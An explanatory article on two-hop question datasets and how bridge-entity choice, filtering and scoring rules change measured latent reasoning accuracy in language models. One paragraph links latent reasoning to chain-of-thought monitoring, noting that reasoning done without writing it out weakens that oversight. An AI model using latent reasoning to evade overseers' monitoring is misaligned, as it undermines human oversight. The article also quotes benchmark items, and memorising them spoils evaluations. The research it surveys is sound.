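# Two-hop question datasets for testing latent reasoning in language models: how the choice of bridge and answer entities changes measured accuracy

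## What a two-hop question is and how latent accuracy is scored

A two-hop question requires combining two separate facts, linked by an entity that the question never names. For example, completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires getting from the song to Stevie Wonder, and from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Researchers use such questions to test whether a large language model can join two facts internally, before it writes anything down. Scores vary a great deal with the choice of entities. In a 2024 evaluation, the same models joined facts about 80% of the time when the unnamed entity was a country and about 6% of the time when it was a year. These percentages are easy to misread, partly because researchers compute them in several ways.

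The "Superstition" example comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They write each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity:

- (e1, r1, e2) = (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)

A two-hop question names the head entity e1, leaves out the bridge entity e2, and has the entity e3 as its answer. If each relation is a function, with r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, then the answer to the whole question is r2(r1(e1)) = e3. A function has only one value for each input, but many real relations have several (a person can have four children), so Yang and colleagues used only triples whose second entity is the only possible one or the best known.

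The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" is the descriptive mention, which refers to the bridge without naming it. A relation composition type is the pair of relations and the kinds of entity they connect, in this case song, singer and mother. Each two-hop question combines two one-hop questions, here "The singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

### Answering without written steps

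A model can answer a two-hop question by first writing out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that reasons step by step first writes that the performer is John Lennon and then names Yoko Ono. A model that answers latently writes "Yoko Ono" immediately, and whatever led to the name happened in its internal computation.

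To test latent reasoning, a tester has to keep the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Balesni and colleagues told the models to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning. They left out reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they reply, because a tester cannot always suppress it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, does include one such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its author wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. The author still estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the Gemini figures.

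The same post tests a borderline case, in which the prompt continues after the question with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler raised accuracy on the post's two-hop questions from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The answer is still latent, because the numbers carry no information about the question and the model does not choose them. But the filler lets the model do more computation before it answers, so a latent score measured with filler is hard to compare with one measured without it.

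Language models can usually write out their reasoning steps, but each step takes time to generate. This is one reason to study what they can do without writing the steps down. Some researchers train models to do the intermediate work in internal states instead. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method of this kind that came close to chain-of-thought accuracy on a two-hop question set while running faster.

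Latent reasoning also matters for knowledge editing, which changes a single fact inside a trained model without retraining it. Suppose an editor corrects the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. The correction also fixes the model's answer to "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" if the model derives that answer from the two underlying facts, but not if it has stored the answer separately. Yang and colleagues conclude that editing the base facts will never be enough where models recall complex facts instead of inferring them.

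The third reason is monitoring. Human overseers can read a model's chain of thought, but this is a weaker safeguard the more the model can do without one. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models struggled to combine even two facts without writing out the steps, this would be evidence that the much longer reasoning behind seriously harmful acts also has to appear in writing.

### Why evaluators ask both one-hop questions

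A model that completes the "Superstition" prompt with the wrong name may not know who sang the song, may know that but not who Stevie Wonder's mother was, or may know both facts but fail to combine them. Only the last kind of error is evidence about composition. To separate these cases, evaluators also ask the two one-hop questions and count a fact as known when the model answers its one-hop question correctly.

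*Hopping Too Late* (2024) checks whether the model knows both facts behind each question. For example, its set of failures includes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" only if the model gets it wrong after completing "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. If only one fact were checked, the model might have failed because it didn't know the other.

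In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions built from them. A second wording of the two-hop questions gave 14. The sample is very small, but ignorance of the facts cannot explain the misses. Models in this test typically erred by giving the bridge entity instead of the final answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they answered "Denmark".

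### Raw accuracy, the compositionality gap and latent composability

Write K for the event that the model knows both facts, and C for the event that it answers the two-hop question correctly and latently. The three common measures are then:

- raw accuracy = P(C)
- compositionality gap = P(not C | K)
- latent composability = P(C | K), computed after the evaluator has removed guessable and unusable cases

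Raw accuracy mixes knowledge with composition, and the law of total probability shows how:

raw accuracy = P(K) × P(C | K) + P(not K) × P(C | not K)

The first product covers questions where the model has learned both facts. The second covers questions where it lacks at least one fact but still answers correctly, either by luck or through a shortcut, for example because the head and the answer appeared together in its training text.

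Take two invented sets of 1,000 questions each, put to one model.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 600 | 300 |
| Correct among those | 240 (40%) | 225 (75%) |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 400 | 700 |
| Correct among those | 20 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Raw accuracy | 26% | 26% |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 25% |

Accuracy is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26 for Set A and 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.26 for Set B. Set A might ask about famous people through a kind of bridge that the model handles badly, and Set B about obscure people through a kind that it handles well. The sets are equally hard in a sense, but a reader can't tell from the 26% alone that the cause is failed composition in Set A and missing knowledge in Set B.

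The last term can also inflate raw accuracy. Suppose the answers in Set B came from a handful of countries, so that the model guessed correctly on 25% of the questions whose facts it lacked. Raw accuracy would rise to 0.225 + 0.175 = 40% with no change in which facts the model has stored or how well it composes them.

These factors do vary separately in real data. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on eighteen tasks, some factual (book, author, birth year) and some not (take a word's antonym, then translate it into Spanish). Across the tasks, the share of items on which the model could do both hops had no correlation with the share on which it could also do the composition.

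If P(K) is close to 1, missing knowledge mostly stops affecting raw accuracy, which is why the LessWrong post can use it. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the post's one-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Its latent two-hop score was still below Opus 4's 31%, so nearly all of its shortfall must come from composition. The post reports the one-hop check only for Opus 4.5, so missing knowledge could explain some of the shortfall of GPT-4, a much older model that scored 9.7%.

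The compositionality gap, a term Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the dependence on P(K) by looking only at questions whose facts the model knows. The denominator varies, so it is worth checking. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap in their text as a share of all examples, but plot it as a share of the examples on which the model can do every hop. Set A has 360 failures with both facts known, which is 36% of all questions and 60% of the known ones. The 60% figure is the gap as defined above, and it is more useful because the 36% figure shrinks whenever a model knows less.

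On their plot, the gap averaged over four tasks fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, though the largest did no better than the next largest. The gap also fell from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini, but o4-mini was allowed 2,000 tokens for reasoning. Its figure is not comparable with the others because it did not have to answer latently.

If the evaluator removed no questions, latent composability would be 1 minus the gap, or 40% on Set A and 75% on Set B. Suppose that 100 of the 600 known questions in Set A are guessable, meaning that the model finds the answer even when a necessary part of the question is cut out, and that the model got 90 of these right. Removing them lowers the score from 240 out of 600, or 40%, to 150 out of 500, or 30%. Suppose also that the replies to another 50 questions were unusable, for instance because the model wrote the bridge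 entity first, and that the gap had counted these as failures. Removing them raises the score to 150 out of 450, or 33%. Readers therefore can't convert a published gap into a composability figure without knowing how many cases of each kind there were.

How much cleaning a question set needs depends on its design. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the plain conditional share, which is the share of two-hop questions answered correctly when both one-hop answers are correct. Its questions are like "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 individuals, so a model is very unlikely to pick the right friend by luck. The share was very low in most of the experiments.

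### Comparing models that know different facts

Conditioning on K means scoring each model on a somewhat different set of questions. Balesni and colleagues drew 1,500 questions for each combination of model and question type, and reported results only on those whose one-hop questions the model had answered. This is the right way to study one model, but it makes the results for 19 models harder to compare.

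The effect can reverse a ranking. For example, a small model might recall both facts for 300 questions, all about famous people, and answer 60% of them correctly. A larger model might recall both facts for those 300 and for another 300 about obscure people. If it correctly answers 70% of the famous ones (210) and 30% of the obscure ones (90), it scores 300 out of 600, or 50%. The larger model does better on the 300 questions they share, but its overall score is ten points lower because it also includes the questions about obscure people.

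Comparative composability fixes this by scoring all models on the questions whose facts every one of them knows:

comparative composability of model m = P(C_m | K_1 and K_2 and … and K_n)

with the same removals as before. In the example it gives 70% against 60%. The price is that the weakest model decides what is in the test. The shared questions will probably lean towards famous entities, there may be few of them, and adding one more weak model to the comparison can change everybody's score.

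### Deciding whether a reply is correct

All of these quantities depend on judging, three times per question, whether a reply matches the expected answer. The simplest rule is exact match, which Khandelwal and Pavlick use. Evaluators usually normalize both strings first by putting them in lower case and stripping punctuation and articles, so that "The Beatles." matches "Beatles". Normalization doesn't match "Lula" with "Lula Mae Hardaway", though they are the same person, so evaluators usually also list aliases for each entity and accept any of them. An incomplete list causes more correct replies to be marked wrong when the answer is a person or a university, which may have a dozen aliases, than when it is a year, which has hardly any.

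The one-hop check reduces this error slightly. The second one-hop question has the same answer as the two-hop question, so a model that uses an unlisted name for that answer will tend to be marked wrong on both. The two-hop question is then excluded from K and does not count as a failure of composition.

A language model can also grade the replies. Balesni and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each reply contained the content of the expected answer, ignoring style and punctuation. This method accepts aliases missing from the answer list, but it can also accept replies that name more than one candidate. For example, "Cynthia Powell or Yoko Ono" contains the right spouse for John Lennon, and a model could raise its score by hedging like this on every question. Evaluators who want a latent score therefore discard replies that list several candidates.

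Replies that name the bridge also need careful scoring. "John Lennon, so Yoko Ono" gives the correct answer, but the model has written down the intermediate step and started its second hop from that text. In their experiments with fine-tuned models (models given extra training on new facts), Balesni and colleagues checked every reply containing the correct answer to make sure it did not also contain the bridge. The LessWrong post uses a stricter rule, which marks a reply wrong if any text comes before the answer, apart from stock openings such as "the answer is".

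A model's latent accuracy depends on whether the evaluator discards replies that name the bridge or marks them wrong. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions, answers 40 of them latently and correctly, and names the bridge on another 20. Its score is 50% (40 of 80) if the evaluator discards those 20 replies and 40% if the evaluator marks them wrong. An evaluator who didn't check for the bridge could report up to 60%, depending on how many of the 20 replies gave the correct answer.

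## How the main multi-hop question sets were built

Test results are evidence about composition only if the questions require both facts, and many published "multi-hop" questions don't. The best-known sets come from research on reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer in paragraphs supplied with the question. Researchers later built sets for models that answer from memory. The sets differ in where the bridge entity comes from, who writes the questions and what the builders filter out, all of which affect how easily a model can skip a hop.

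### HotpotQA: bridges from Wikipedia links

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) took its bridges from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can serve as a bridge. In the paper's example, "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge is Thom Yorke. Crowd workers saw the opening paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that required both.

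HotpotQA took its bridges only from hand-picked categories of pages, because not every linked article makes a good bridge. The paper gives countries as an example of a poor one, since many articles link to a country without having much in common with it. Models in the 2024 evaluation, however, composed facts best when the bridge was a country. This doesn't contradict HotpotQA's choice, which was based on what a crowd worker could sensibly ask rather than what a model could answer.

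About a quarter of the collection effort went into comparison questions, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams. These questions name both entities, so there is no hidden bridge to find. The builders also sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand, and only 42 were simple chains, in which the reader finds the bridge and then answers a second question about it.

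The full set has 112,779 questions. The builders put 18,089 of them in the training data because they came from workers whose questions mostly needed only one paragraph to answer. They added another 56,814 because a baseline model already answered them with high confidence. The test questions come from the remainder. In the standard setting, each question comes with the two paragraphs it was written from (the gold paragraphs) and eight distractors that share words with the question.

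The usual metric is F1, which gives partial credit for words that a reply shares with the expected answer. The 2018 baseline model scored 59, and a crowd worker scored about 91.

### How many HotpotQA questions need only one hop

The HotpotQA builders estimated that about 6% of their sampled questions could be answered from one of the two gold paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) also considered the distractor paragraphs and reported a much higher figure in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*.

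One paper introduced a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The model used BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, and took its answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. It scored 67 F1, while the best published system at the time scored just under 70.

One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to find the animal (the bonobo) in one paragraph and its old name (the pygmy chimpanzee) in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve.

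People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, and they scored 82 F1. Another group, who had all ten paragraphs, scored 87. The researchers then went through 100 bridge questions to see what made the short route possible:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hops | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught (the paragraphs mention several universities) |
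| One hop, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer (only one actress in the paragraphs held such a post) |
| One hop, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The industrialist and shipbuilder who founded Kaiser Ventures (it had only one founder) |
| One hop, with nothing to compose | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison |

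The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Much of the shortcut comes from the type of answer the question requires. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52. They also tried to fix the dataset by swapping in distractors that led the model to wrong answers. The model's score fell to 47, but rose to 60 after retraining on distractors of the same kind.

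Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar test on single sentences. Their model scored every sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random pick. One question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, shares so many words with the question that a model can match the two without learning which company the family owns.

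The 57% probably overestimates one-hop solvability, because finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, and a sentence may contain several candidate answers. Chen and Durrett's other result is harder to discount. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten randomly drawn options, and a model that saw no paragraphs chose correctly 68% of the time.

A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a system made both hops, though none of this proves that a given system skipped the first hop on a given question.

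### 2WikiMultiHopQA: bridges from a database

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which uses hand-written templates instead of crowd workers to generate its questions. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples. Two triples that share an entity form a chain, such as from *La La Land* to its distributor, Summit Entertainment, and from there to the company's founder, Bernd Eichinger. A template turns this chain into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"

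For each chain, the builders required the summary of the head's Wikipedia article to mention the bridge but not the answer, and the summary of the bridge's article to mention the answer.

Automatic construction also produces errors. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the matching Wikipedia sentence describes her only as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

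Of the set's 192,606 questions, 7,478 use one of 28 logical rules that merge two relations into one. For example, a mother's father is a maternal grandfather, so a question can be written as "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" This wording is more natural, but it no longer mentions the bridge entity, Lincoln's mother. A reader given the two paragraphs still has to combine them, but a model answering from memory may have learned who Lincoln's grandfather was directly, in which case the question has only one hop.

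Ho and colleagues repeated the single-hop test on their own data. A BERT model that could not combine paragraphs scored 55.9 F1, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, and they conclude that many of their questions need more than one hop. But a single-hop model they used to split the data solved 154,878 questions, four fifths of the total, and they put those in the training data. Guessing accounts for some of that success, since 31% of all answers in the dataset are "yes" or "no".

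### MuSiQue: joining questions only if each hop is needed

Builders of earlier datasets wrote two-hop questions and then looked for the ones that a model could solve in one hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) started from one-hop questions and joined two of them only if answering the second required the answer to the first.

They give a simple calculation of why this matters. Suppose a model answers a one-hop question with probability p when it has the answer to the previous hop, and with probability r when it doesn't. Going through all k hops succeeds with probability at most p^k, while jumping straight to the last hop can succeed with probability r, however long the chain is. With invented values of p = 0.9 and r = 0.75, the full route succeeds 81% of the time on a two-hop question and the jump 75%. On a four-hop question, the full route drops to 66% and the jump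 stays at 75%. Making the chain longer therefore doesn't make a question set a better test of multi-hop reasoning unless r is small.

The one-hop questions came from five existing datasets. Two questions could form a pair if they came with different paragraphs, the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second, and the answer to the second did not appear in the first. The shared entity is the bridge. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Three automatic checks confirmed that the name referred to the same entity in both places. People then wrote the combined question, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and rejected only 8% of the pairs as faulty.

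Between the pairing and the writing came the filter that distinguishes MuSiQue from its predecessors. Let M be a strong question-answering model and C the supplied paragraphs. A pair stays in only if:

- M, given C and the second question with the bridge blanked out, fails to produce the answer
- M, given either one-hop question without any paragraphs, fails to produce that question's answer

The first condition addresses the bonobo problem. The paragraphs must include more than one plausible successor, so that "Who succeeded ___?" can't be answered from them with the name left blank. The second condition is meant to make the model read the paragraphs instead of relying on memory or on patterns in the data.

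The final set has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. A single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower than on earlier sets, and the gap between people and models was three times as large. Trivedi and colleagues also made a version that pairs each question with an unanswerable twin, created by removing the supporting text from the paragraphs. A system that gives any plausible answer will tend to get the twin wrong. The guarantee depends on M, though, and a stronger model might find a shortcut that M missed.

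All three sets are still in use, and MuSiQue is still the hardest. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions from each set, with a retrieval system that selected the text. Without special prompting, the model correctly answered 78% of the HotpotQA questions, 49% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 35% of the MuSiQue questions. The 2018 and 2019 scores were F1 on ten supplied paragraphs, so comparing them with these results does not show how much models have improved.

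Even current models can give a right answer without sound reasoning. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) read the written reasoning of six models on the three sets. On MuSiQue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had very high answer accuracy, but the share of its outputs with fully correct reasoning was substantially lower. The researchers also had to drop a quarter of their 1,440 outputs because the supplied text did not contain the answer.

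LoCoMo, a newer benchmark of questions about very long conversations, has the same problem as older benchmarks in its "multi-hop" category. In *PRISM*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that follows links between conversation entries, and found that switching this feature off made almost no difference on LoCoMo. To find out why, they examined 50 randomly chosen multi-hop questions. Only 3 needed a hidden bridge. For 36 of the 50, every relevant passage shared a name or topic with the question, so a search using the question's own terms could find it.

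Fifty questions is a small sample, and Peng and colleagues were explaining a disappointing result of their own. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the share of questions with a hidden bridge is 2.1% to 16.5%. Even at the top of that range, about five in six of the "multi-hop" questions have no hidden bridge.

### Why document questions test latent recall poorly

When an evaluator tests whether a model can join two facts it has memorized, leaving the paragraphs in the prompt lets the model read both facts, including the name of the bridge, instead of recalling them. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed either to find the facts in the text or to join them. In tests by Zarrinkia and colleagues, the retrieved text ran to about 10,000 tokens (word pieces), and it contained the answer in between 73% and 84% of the errors.

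Deleting the paragraphs and having the model answer from memory removes one shortcut but doesn't fix redundant questions. Knowing the type of answer no longer settles the Corliss Archer question, because Wikipedia has many actresses who held a government post. But the Kaiser Ventures question can still be answered from the company's name alone, because the company has only one founder.

Deleting the paragraphs also means that a question can test latent recall only if the model already knows both facts. This is most a problem for MuSiQue, because its second filter removes questions whose one-hop parts the filtering model could answer without the text. The filter suits a reading test, but it removes the questions that should be kept for a memory test. Current models know more than those of 2021 and will know many of the remaining facts, but the set probably still leans towards facts that are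 hard to recall.

In 2WikiMultiHopQA the difficulty comes from obscure entities. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, who died in 1722. A model that answers from memory and gets this wrong most likely never learned the facts. If most questions are like this, raw accuracy mainly measures what the model knows.

An evaluator can still use part of these sets by asking the model the one-hop questions and keeping only the chains for which it answers all of them correctly. MuSiQue is convenient for this because it includes the one-hop questions. Few questions may remain, however. Even before this filtering, only 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set have two hops, according to *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026).

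### Sets built for answering from memory

Press and colleagues introduced Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 two-hop questions in 17 categories, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The head is a famous person, the bridge is the person's place or year of birth, and the second hop asks for a fact about that place or year. A typical question would be "What is the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?"

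The questions were meant to combine common facts in uncommon ways. Facts about celebrities' births and the capitals of countries appear constantly in ordinary text, so a model should know both. People rarely have a reason to combine the two in writing, so the model should have to work out the answer. Later researchers checked whether the head entity and the answer appear together in training text.

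Press and colleagues found a compositionality gap of about 40% across OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Larger models recalled more of the single facts, but the gap did not shrink. This finding covers models from 2022 and earlier, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's Llama 3 results show that it did not hold for every later family.

Because such a set has so few kinds of bridge, its pooled score depends heavily on the mixture. At the rates from the 2024 evaluation, about 80% through countries and 6% through years, a model that knows all the facts would score 61.5% on a set with three quarters of its questions going through countries and the rest through years. With the proportions reversed, it would score 24.5%.

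The same paper introduced Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions written by hand from Wikipedia articles. It includes only questions that Google's search engine answered wrongly, so there is probably no popular page that states the answer to the combined question. GPT-3 got fewer than a fifth of the questions right when it answered directly, and more than half when it first wrote out and answered follow-up questions.

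Bamboogle's 125 questions are more varied than the template-based questions in Compositional Celebrities, but there are too few for fine comparisons. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 percentage points. Splitting the questions by bridge type would leave only a handful in each group.

MQuAKE, published in 2023, was built to test knowledge editing, and its questions follow chains of up to four Wikidata facts. Zhong and colleagues found that existing editing methods could make a model repeat the new fact but mostly failed to change its answers to the multi-hop questions that depended on it.

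The set is also useful for studying unedited models, because it gives several wordings of each question and lists every intermediate fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to study where the bridge and answer appear inside a model, after sorting the questions by which facts the model could recall. Llama 3 8B recalled both facts for 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of them correctly (59%). It recalled all the facts for 672 four-hop questions and answered 275 correctly (41%). The accuracy of GPT-J, an older and weaker model, fell from 44% on two-hop questions to 19% on four-hop questions.

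These shares do not measure latent composability, because the sorting does not remove questions that a model can guess. They also average over whatever bridges the Wikidata chains contain. To measure how much the bridge matters, an evaluator needs many questions for each relation composition type. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues organized their set, TwoHopFact, this way.

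## Choosing the bridge entity

We can learn about a kind of bridge by sorting questions by relation composition type, as TwoHopFact does, only if the model must find the bridge to answer. Whether the model must do this depends on the first relation, the names in the question, the wording of the description, and the dataset as a whole, including how many questions share a bridge.

### Conditions on a single bridge

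The first relation must give a single bridge entity. "The author of the novel *Good Omens* was born in the town of" doesn't, because Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the book together, and they were born in different places. If the answer list contains only Pratchett's birthplace, a model that gives Gaiman's gets no credit for a correct answer. For TwoHopFact, Yang and colleagues kept only novels with a single author. The direction of the relation also matters, since most novels have one author but many authors have written several novels.

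The 80% figure for countries and the 6% figure for years come from SOCRATES, a later dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). The dataset leaves out whole relations that tend to have several values, such as a person's children.

Even when a relation has only one value at a time, that value can change. TwoHopFact fixes presidents and CEOs as of 1 January 2022, a date chosen to suit the Llama 2 models being tested. For "The president of South Korea was born in the city of", the bridge is Moon Jae-in, who left office that May, so a model with newer training data may well use a different president as the bridge. The question "The CEO of X was born in the country of" mixes two dates. Its answer is India, because Parag Agrawal ran the company in January 2022, but the company was then called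 Twitter and became X in 2023, after he had left. SOCRATES avoids such cases by leaving out CEOs and spouses.

The question also must not name the bridge. TwoHopFact excludes cases where the head and the bridge are the same entity, since a model could copy the name. But different entities can have overlapping names, as in the TwoHopFact question "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president", whose bridge is the Republic of Artsakh. The question passes the rule because the anthem and the country are different entities, even though the anthem's title includes "Artsakh". SOCRATES compares the names themselves and drops questions in which the name of the head, bridge or answer contains one of the others.

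The head entity's name can suggest the bridge entity without containing it. In "The country where the University of Washington is located has the national anthem named", a model can infer the United States from the place name "Washington" without knowing anything about the university. It may not even need the country, because "Washington" probably often appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in training text. The same question about the country where Natalie Portman was born is a fair test, because nothing in her name suggests that she was born in Israel.

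Finally, the description should not be a fixed alias for the bridge. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president that the phrase is nearly a second name for him. A model can process it much as it processes "JFK", so the question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" can leave only the birthday to look up. "The president whom Ulysses S. Grant succeeded" is a better description of Johnson because it is not a standard title. The boundary is vague, since any fact that a model has learned well is a familiar pairing of words, including the pairing of "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder.

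### How many bridges there are, and how many heads share one

Even when every question in a dataset meets these conditions, a model can still find the dataset easy by guessing or relying on memorized answers. Like Press and colleagues, Yang and colleagues wanted common facts in uncommon combinations. They found that such combinations typically occur when there are many possible bridges and many heads lead to each one. The number of bridges affects how well a model can guess, and the number of heads affects what it could have memorized.

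Let p(b) be the share of questions whose bridge is b, and let b* be the most common bridge. A model that ignores the head and always assumes b* gives the same answer, r2(b*), to every question. Its accuracy is then:

share of questions whose answer is r2(b*) ≥ p(b*)

Suppose a dataset asks for the currency of each of 100 people's countries, and 40 of the people are American. Always answering "the US dollar" scores at least 40%. If two of the others are from Ecuador, which also uses the dollar, it scores 42%. Including many possible bridge entities does not prevent this if one of them dominates. If 190 countries appeared equally often, always guessing the same country would be right about 0.5% of the time, ignoring shared currencies.

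The one-hop check doesn't remove correct answers that the model reaches by default. The model may know that each of the 40 people is American and that the American currency is the dollar, and still answer "the dollar" by default, without combining those facts. An evaluator would count all 40 answers as successful compositions.

When more head entities share a bridge, a smaller proportion of the head-answer combinations is likely to appear in training text, so a model is less likely to have learned a direct link from head to answer. Suppose 500 well-known people were born in 1984 and 20 notable events happened that year. That makes 520 single facts but 500 × 20 = 10,000 combinations of a person with an event.

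TwoHopFact has 141 questions of a relation composition type that a model can answer without recalling the bridge entity. One reads "The main character of the novel *I Capture the Castle* was created by". The bridge is Cassandra Mortmain, a character associated with that one novel, and the answer is Dodie Smith, who also wrote the novel. Any page about the book is likely to name Smith, so a model can give her name without recalling Mortmain. SOCRATES excludes this type.

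A bridge can have many possible heads without dominating the question set, provided the set uses few of them. For example, thousands of well-known people may share a birth year, which keeps direct links from person to answer rare, while the question set includes only a few people from each year.

### How TwoHopFact was built

Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact from Wikidata in the following steps:

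1. They chose the first relations by hand, together with the kind of head each one starts from. This gave 19 types of descriptive mention, such as a song's singer, a country's president or the city where a university has its headquarters.
2. For each kind of bridge, they chose common second relations that would give enough facts with a single answer. This produced the 52 relation composition types.
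3. They wrote one database query for each type, and preferred the entities with the most reference links, as a sign that they are well known. When a query returned too much and timed out, they tightened it, for instance by requiring more links.
4. They removed cases where the head was the bridge, limited repeated bridges within each type, and down-sampled to make the types less uneven.
5. They turned the facts into text with handwritten templates.

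Each question combines two templates. One uses the head entity to describe the bridge entity, such as "the author of the novel *Ubik*", and the other adds the second relation, such as "… was born in the city of". Filling the gap with the description gives the two-hop question, "The author of the novel *Ubik* was born in the city of". Filling it with "Philip K. Dick" gives the one-hop question with the same answer, Chicago.

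The set has 45,595 such pairs. It doesn't include the other one-hop question, "The author of the novel *Ubik* is", so an evaluator who wants to measure the compositionality gap has to add it. Each relation has only one template, so if a type scores badly, the cause could be the kind of bridge or an awkward wording, and an evaluator can't tell which from the set alone.

The paper states that bridges are unique within each type, but it also reports that the most common bridge accounts for 15% of the questions in one type. Both cannot be literally true of the finished set, because every type has at least 31 questions, so a bridge that appeared only once could make up at most 1/31, or 3.2%, of its type. The 15% figure is the one to rely on. A model that always assumed the most common bridge could therefore get at least 15% of that type right, and the guaranteed score from this strategy is no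 higher in the other types. The actual score could be much higher because different bridges can share an answer. For example, hundreds of novelists may have been born in the same country.

The types still differ in size after down-sampling. By the paper's counts, the largest is the headquarters country of a video game's developer, with 3,761 questions (8.25%), although the text lists the birth city of a novel's author as the largest, at 7.41%. The smallest, the spouse of an organization's CEO, has 31 questions. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on 31 questions is about ±18 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish most types from one another.

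The rule against identical heads and bridges also allows questions whose answer is the same as the head. The answer to "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" is Somalia, so a model can get it right by repeating the only country in the question.

### Sets that start from the bridge

*TwoHopFact* starts from a pair of relations and then looks for entities that fit, whereas *Hopping Too Late* starts with the bridge entities. It takes the entities with the most Wikidata statements from a list of entity types and uses them as bridges. It then uses a list of relations to attach a head on one side and an answer on the other, producing 82,020 queries.

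Starting from the bridge makes it easy to collect many questions, because a well-documented entity has many possible heads and answers. It also repeats the same bridges across questions. To catch default answers, the researchers gave each model two versions of every query with part of it removed. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the query for that model. This removed between 10% of the queries (for Pythia 12B, an older open model) and 14% (for Llama 3 70B).

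The researchers then balanced the bridge types, but only in the samples they used for their experiments. For each model they drew up to 100 correctly answered queries per bridge type, and up to 50 that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts. Many types fell short of the limit. Llama 3 70B had 656 correct cases, so at most six types can have reached 100. The researchers sampled successes and failures separately to compare what happens inside the model in each case, so these samples can't be used to calculate accuracy.

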